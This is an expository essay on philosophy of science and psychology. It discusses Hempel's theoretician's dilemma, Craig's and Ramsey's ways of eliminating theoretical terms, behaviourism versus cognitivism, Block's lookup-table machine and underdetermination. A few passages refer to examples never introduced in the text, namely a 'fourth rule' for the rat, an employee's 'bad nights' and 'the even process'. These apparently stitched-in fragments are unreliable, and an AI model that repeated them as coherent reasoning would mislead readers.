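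Hempel's *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958) considers a version of the argument that covers every science. Scientists use theories to explain events, predict future ones and work out past ones. Terms such as "electron" or "thirst" help by connecting some observations with others. If the terms do this, a law that connects the observations directly could do the same job, so the terms are unnecessary. They are also unnecessary if they fail to connect the observations. Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022) gives the conclusion as "the terms and principles of any theory are unnecessary."

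Hempel didn't believe this, and set out to find the faulty premise. He couldn't simply deny that the direct laws exist, because William Craig had proved in 1953 that a logician can always construct them. A theory of three sentences shows how:

1. Every rat that has gone a day without water is thirsty.
2. Every thirsty rat drinks when it finds water.
3. Every thirsty rat presses a lever that delivers water.

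"Thirsty" is the only term here for something we can't observe. To remove it, we program a machine to list everything that follows from the three sentences, by working through all possible proofs in order of length. We then cross out every line that contains "thirsty". The remaining lines include "Every rat that has gone a day without water drinks when it finds water", the corresponding sentence about the lever, and endless trivial variants, such as "Every rat that has gone a day without water drinks or sings when it finds water".

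This list isn't yet a proper set of axioms, because we can't always tell whether a given sentence is on it. A sentence that hasn't appeared after a million lines might still appear later. Craig solved this by writing the first sentence once, the second twice, the third three times and so on, joining the copies with "and". To check whether a sentence repeated three times is an axiom, we only have to run the machine as far as the third entry and compare. Repeating a sentence doesn't change its meaning, so the new theory has the same observable consequences as the old one. For theories stated in probabilities, summing over the hidden states also removes them without changing the observable predictions.

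Craig's list is of little practical use. Two sentences would be enough for this tiny theory, since the one about drinking and the one about the lever imply all the others, but many theories have no such short version. The even process, for example, takes only a few sentences to describe using its two hidden states. If we can describe only which symbol follows which, we can't express "an even number of 1s" in a single sentence, so Craig's list has to rule out infinitely many forbidden strings one by one.

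We also need the original theory to produce the list, because the machine derives every line from it. And the list is hard to repair. Suppose rats that have gone without water still drink but no longer press the lever. With the original theory, we can infer that the third sentence is probably wrong. In Craig's version, infinitely many axioms are false, and the list doesn't show what they have in common.

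### Ramsey's method

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a tidier method in 1929. First join the three sentences with "and". Then replace "is thirsty" with "has X" everywhere, and put "There is a property X such that" at the front. If W stands for going a day without water, D for drinking and L for pressing the lever, the result is

∃X ∀r [(W(r) → X(r)) and (X(r) → D(r)) and (X(r) → L(r))].

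In words, there is some property X such that every rat that has gone a day without water has X, and every rat that has X drinks and presses the lever when it can. This Ramsey sentence is short and has the same observable consequences as the original theory. It doesn't use the word "thirsty", but it still implies that the rats have some property. Hempel thought it avoided hypothetical entities only in name.

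How much the sentence claims depends on what counts as a property. If anything counts, X could be the property of having gone a day without water. The first part is then trivially true, and the other two are just the observable laws. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 against a similar idea of Bertrand Russell's. To say anything about the inside of the rat, a theorist has to add that X is a present condition of the animal that is caused by going without water and causes drinking. In 1972 the philosopher David Lewis used Ramsey's method in this way to define mental states by their causes and effects, not to get rid of them.

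### Hempel's reply

Hempel answered the dilemma by pointing out that scientists also use theories to draw conclusions that are only probable. Suppose a rat whose history we don't know drinks as soon as it finds water. Thirst would explain the drinking, although the second sentence of the toy theory doesn't say that every rat that drinks is thirsty. We can infer that the rat is probably thirsty and will therefore probably press the lever. Craig's version gives us no such way to infer pressing from drinking. If we learn that the rat has had water all day, neither of Craig's two main laws applies.

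Suppose one in ten rats with plenty of water is thirsty anyway, perhaps from salty food. Thirsty rats always drink and press. The others drink with probability 0.2 and press with probability 0.1, independently. A rat with plenty of water then presses with probability 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19. If we have seen it drink, the probability that it is thirsty rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.36, and the probability that it will press rises to 0.42.

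This is a good reply to Craig, whose list contains only what strictly follows from the theory. It is much weaker against a behavioural model stated in probabilities. If we sum over thirst, we keep the relation between the two responses. A rat that has drunk still presses with probability 0.42, and a behaviourist can record that figure without explaining it.

Hempel later became dissatisfied with how he had posed the problem. Lutz, in *On Hempel on Hempel*, quotes lectures from around 1970 in which Hempel called the account of theories behind his 1958 paper misleading. Hempel (1988) still separated a theory's own vocabulary from the words people understood before it, but argued that theories rarely imply strict laws about observations, because each prediction assumes that nothing interferes. A rat that has gone a day without water may not drink if it is frightened, so the direct law would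 need the exception "unless frightened", and fear is another inner state.

The behaviourist can again use probabilities, averaging over frightened and calm rats. But the average will differ between quiet and noisy laboratories, so she will need to find out which features of a laboratory affect it.

### What prediction leaves unexplained

Hempel was also the best-known defender of the view that scientists explain an event by deriving it from a law and earlier conditions. On that view, explanation is very close to prediction. Moore recounts a famous objection. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long. We can calculate either length from the other, but only the pole's height explains the shadow's length. A reliable law connecting two observable things can therefore let us predict one of them without explaining it.

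Jerry Fodor thought behaviourist laws fail in this way, and used a drinks machine as an example. If a drink costs two coins and someone puts in one and walks away, the next customer gets a drink for one coin. Fodor said the machine's inner state explains this and the customer's coin alone doesn't. The behaviourist can reply that the first coin is part of the machine's history.

But suppose a mechanic moves the machine's counter forward by hand. The next customer again gets a drink for one coin. The behaviourist can add the mechanic's action to the history too, but the only relevant thing it has in common with the first customer's coin is that both moved the counter. Someone who knows about the counter can see why both events have the same effect, and can think of others that would.

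Skinner set a stricter standard for inner causes. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society. Chapter 6* quotes him as saying that an inner cause is no explanation "until it has itself been explained". This makes more sense as a warning against treating a name as an explanation than as a literal rule, which would leave nothing explained because environmental causes have earlier causes too.

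Scott Alexander's *Behaviorism: Beware Anthropomorphizing Humans* (2011), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, defends the warning against explaining behaviour by hidden states. If we attribute a woman's behaviour to "an overly emotional personality", we seem to have explained it and stop looking for a cause. Alexander compares the behaviourists to people playing a long game in which nobody may say "want", "feel", "hope" or "decide". He thinks that if someone runs away from a wasp, we learn more from her previous encounters with wasps than from the fact that she felt scared.

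Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Comedy of Behaviorism* (2008) criticises the behaviourists with the example of a man who is punched while his hands are tied. If we suppose only that he has learned to punch back, we can't predict what he will do. Supposing that he is angry lets us expect a kick, a bite or a spiteful phone call two months later, even if he has never taken revenge in those ways before.

Yudkowsky did not think that the word "angry" explained the man, though. We make these predictions by imagining ourselves in his place, so we are using one brain we don't understand to predict another. Knowing the word doesn't let anyone write a program that gets angry. Yudkowsky concluded that researchers can test such hypotheses scientifically but can't accept them as final theories. Language models can now predict acts of revenge too, but nobody can write down the rule they use.

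Ramsey's method can show how much of a theory of anger remains when we don't rely on empathy to understand it. If we replace "anger" with X, the theory becomes the claim that a punch produces some state X, which makes kicking, biting and spiteful phone calls more likely. This claim still predicts, for example, that among people who have just been punched, those who kick will also be more likely to make spiteful phone calls. But if the list of behaviours ends with "and other kinds of revenge", the theory depends on readers already knowing what counts as revenge.

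### Block's machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that always behaves intelligently but, he thought, has no intelligence. Its programmers write out every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, so the machine has a sensible reply to anything a judge types. When the judge sends a message, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and sends its reply. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with the three messages so far, and so on.

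The machine is a physical version of a behavioural model, since it looks up a response for each stimulus and history. Nobody could build it, because even if the judge had only 1,000 possible messages to choose from at each of 50 turns, the programmers would have to provide for 10¹⁵⁰ sequences of messages, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block was attacking the definition of intelligence as just the ability to respond sensibly, and for that purpose the machine only has to be conceivable.

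If Block is right that the machine isn't intelligent, the definition is false, because whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on how the machine or person produced it. This is a serious problem for analytical behaviourists, but not for the claim that psychologists can predict behaviour without inner states, since a copy of the table would predict the machine's replies perfectly.

Skinner could also accept Block's verdict, because he wasn't trying to define intelligence. He could say that a person and the machine have different histories, since a person learns to talk, whereas programmers wrote each of the machine's replies. The example also doesn't show that people have representations. A better reason to think people don't work like the machine is that such a table wouldn't fit in anyone's head.

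Some readers will disagree with Block. They may distrust intuitions about an object too big for the universe, or think that anything able to talk so well deserves to be called intelligent. If they are right, the right behaviour may be enough for intelligence. But the machine and a person would still arrive at their replies differently, and a psychologist would want to know how people do it. Whether or not Block is right, cognitivism could still be true of people, and we would still need evidence about them.

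### Do the two schools answer different questions?

Roger Schnaitter argued in *Behaviorism is not cognitive and cognitivism is not behavioral* that the two schools address different things and only appear to be rivals. Behaviourists want to establish how behaviour relates to the context in which it occurs, while cognitivists want to discover the design of the internal machinery that makes an organism capable of behaving in that context. If both addressed the same thing, we might expect to be able to do without one of them.

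Much ordinary research fits this description. A therapist trying to reduce a child's tantrums needs to know what usually happens after one, while a neurologist trying to explain why a patient can't form new memories needs to understand the mechanisms of memory. Moore quotes the psychologist Michael Wessells, who made a similar point in the early 1980s. Wessells thought behaviourists found cognitive explanations fictional because they didn't lead back to the environment, while cognitivists found behavioural explanations incomplete because they didn't say how the environment has its effects.

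However, the answers to the two questions can still conflict, because the machinery determines how behaviour depends on context. For example, the rule that rats learn only from reward was a claim about context, and Tolman's theory that rats form mental maps correctly implied that it was false. Schnaitter's division explains why neither school can replace the other, but each can still show that the other has made a mistake.

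### Two theories, or one in two notations?

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines the choice between two theories when it can't give us good reason to prefer either. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that we can never be sure this situation is permanent, because scientists keep inventing instruments, and they keep learning background facts that allow old theories to make new predictions. *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, 2010) illustrates this with two theories, standard physics and standard physics plus an undetectable dragon in the garage. The theories make the same predictions today, but in a hundred years somebody might build a "dragonometer" that could test for the dragon.

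Something like this has happened in psychology, since nobody could look for Tolman's map inside a rat until researchers learned to record from place cells. But Laudan and Leplin's argument needs two theories that stay fixed while the observations change. A behaviourist who adds every new measurement to her table changes her theory to match whatever is observed, so no instrument could refute her approach.

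Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from equivalent theories. If a philosopher can prove in a few pages that two theories have the same observable consequences, the theories must have similar structures, because the proof has to use those structures. They may therefore be one theory in two notations, especially if we can translate each into the other without loss. If one theory has an extra part, that part may correspond to nothing real, since the other theory has the same observable consequences without it.

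Einstein reasoned like this in 1905. When a magnet and a wire move relative to each other, a current flows in the wire. The physics of the time gave one explanation if the magnet was moving and another if the wire was, although the current was the same. Einstein concluded that both explanations described the same situation. Frost-Arnold and Magnus point out that he could conclude this only by giving up absolute motion, which both explanations had seemed to assume.

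Some disputes in psychology could probably be treated the same way. Ostwald and colleagues showed that in one learning task a Bayesian belief and a Rescorla–Wagner expectation are interchangeable. If nothing about timing or the brain distinguishes the two, a dispute over which one a person "really" has is about notation. A model with a hidden state and the behavioural model we get by summing over that state are not interchangeable in this way. Summing loses information, so we can derive the behavioural model from the hidden-state model but not the reverse. The hidden state is an extra part of the theory, and we have to ask whether it is needed.

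Norton contrasts Newton's idea of absolute rest with a hypothetical claim about creation. Newton believed that one state of motion was true rest, but his mechanics makes the same predictions whichever state that is, so observations can't identify it. Physicists now treat absolute rest as a fiction. In the second example, someone says that the world began in 4004 BC, complete with fossils. He needs the ordinary history of life to say which fossils there are, and then he denies that history. The fossils support precise dates in ordinary geology, but nothing about them supports 4004 BC over another date of creation. Norton calls denying such a well-supported part of a theory "gratuitous impoverishment".

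In psychology, identifiability helps to tell these cases apart. The fourth rule for the lever-pressing rat is like absolute rest, because giving it to the rat changes no prediction. The employee's bad nights are different, because we can work out how frequent they are from three kinds of mishap if the independence assumption holds. A behaviourist who calculated her table from the sleep model and then denied that there were any bad nights would be like the man with the fossils, but not if she merely left them out.

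Frost-Arnold and Magnus doubt that any rule can settle when rival theories are identical, but they offer two considerations. We shouldn't merge two theories if we have reason to expect that future observations will separate them. Before neutrino detectors existed, physicists could reasonably expect better technology to find neutrinos, but no improved microscope would bring them closer to detecting absolute velocity. We also shouldn't discard something that helps scientists develop a theory, even if it never makes an observable difference.

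The first consideration favours keeping inner states, since researchers already detect some and can expect to detect more. It gives less support to claims about what those states represent. Frost-Arnold and Magnus discuss W. V. O. Quine's example of two linguists who separately write manuals for translating an unknown language. The manuals disagree about what some sentences mean but fit all the speakers' behaviour equally well. Quine concluded that neither manual is the one correct translation. Nobody expects an instrument that detects meanings, so anyone who disagrees with Quine has to show that meanings are useful in a theory. The claim that activity in a rat's brain represents a place may need the same kind of defence.

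### Tools, glosses and real representations

Moore accepts usefulness as the test and thinks most mental explanations fail it. He says radical behaviourists oppose these explanations for pragmatic reasons, not because of a view about what exists. He also rejects the idea that words get their meaning by standing for things. A driver who presses the accelerator at a green light isn't using the pedal to represent the light, and Moore thinks saying "thirst" is similarly something people do in certain circumstances. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether "thirst" abbreviates observations or names a hidden thing. He would instead ask what leads people to say it, which might be a private sensation, a bodily condition, a tendency to act or just a habit of language.

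Moore describes one such habit well. Someone acts intelligently, so we say that he shows intelligence, and before long we say that he acts that way because he has intelligence. But Moore also quotes a 1974 passage in which Skinner makes a large concession. Skinner says it is a mistake to explain a fluid's slow flow by its viscosity, yet he calls a molecular explanation of viscosity "a step forward", and molecules are hidden parts of the fluid. He expected physiologists to take the corresponding step for behaviour, but if usefulness is the test, a theory of inner processing could provide it too.

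Other researchers close to behaviourism are less hostile to mental terms. *Technological Tactics of an Avian Assassin*, a 2025 post from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, describes a paper in which José Burgos and Peter Killeen argue that behaviourists should stop fighting mentalism. They say many standard objections to mentalism are weak or nonsensical, and that behaviourists repeat them because having an enemy is motivating. They think behaviour analysis has enough good experiments and applications to justify itself. This seems right, because one research programme's success isn't evidence that another has failed. But ending the dispute wouldn't settle whether people and animals have representations.

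The psychologist Thomas Zentall treats cognitive terms as research tools. He agrees with behaviourists that saying a representation caused a response explains little, but he asks what evidence for the supposed process could not be explained by a simpler account. By looking for that evidence, we either learn something about the process or find a reason to drop the term.

The ABAI post's main example is a hawk that hunted in a city street. When a pedestrian pressed the button at a crossing, the signal began to click and cars started to queue. The hawk flew to a nearby tree, waited until the queue was about ten cars long, flew low behind the cars and turned sharply into a garden where small birds were feeding. Vladimir Dinets, who observed it, inferred that the hawk had a mental map, because it could not see its prey until the end of the attack. The post suggests that a behaviour analyst would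 see a chain of responses, in which each step cues the next. On Zentall's approach, "map" is a useful word if it suggests a test, such as blocking the hawk's usual path to see whether it finds another. The word could be useful even if the hawk doesn't find one.

Zentall's position is a form of instrumentalism, the view that scientists can use theoretical terms as tools without believing in what the terms seem to name. Realists think this doesn't explain why the tools work. If researchers assume that a rat has a map and keep making correct predictions that they wouldn't otherwise have made, the simplest explanation would be that the rat has one. This argument is weak when a theorist has adjusted the map to fit known results, but stronger when recordings and behaviour agree, as they did in Gridchyn and colleagues' experiment on replay. The philosopher Nicholas Shea defended a realist account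 in 2018, arguing that what a state represents helps explain why an animal succeeds when the state is accurate and fails when it isn't.

Frances Egan's deflationary account lies between these views. She accepts that inner states exist and that brains compute with them, but thinks researchers add claims about what these states represent as a gloss, for their own purposes. For example, a desert ant that walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north in search of food can head straight back to its nest, 5 metres away, because something in it adds up its movements. On Egan's account, the scientific theory specifies which mathematical function the ant's nervous system computes, here vector addition, and how it does so. Calling the result "the position of the nest" is a gloss that helps us see why adding vectors gets the ant home. In another animal, the same mechanism might add the same vectors for a purpose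 unrelated to nests.

This account may disappoint behaviourists, because the computation is real and happens inside the ant. It also gives many cognitivists less than they want, because the content plays no part in the explanation. Realists about content and Egan describe mistakes differently. If an experimenter picks up the ant as it sets off for home and puts it down somewhere else, it walks to where the nest would have been if the ant hadn't been moved. A realist can say that the ant misrepresents the position of its nest. Egan can say that the ant added correctly, and that the result is a mistake only relative to the task of getting home. Both accounts predict that the ant will walk to the same spot, so repeating the experiment won't decide between them.
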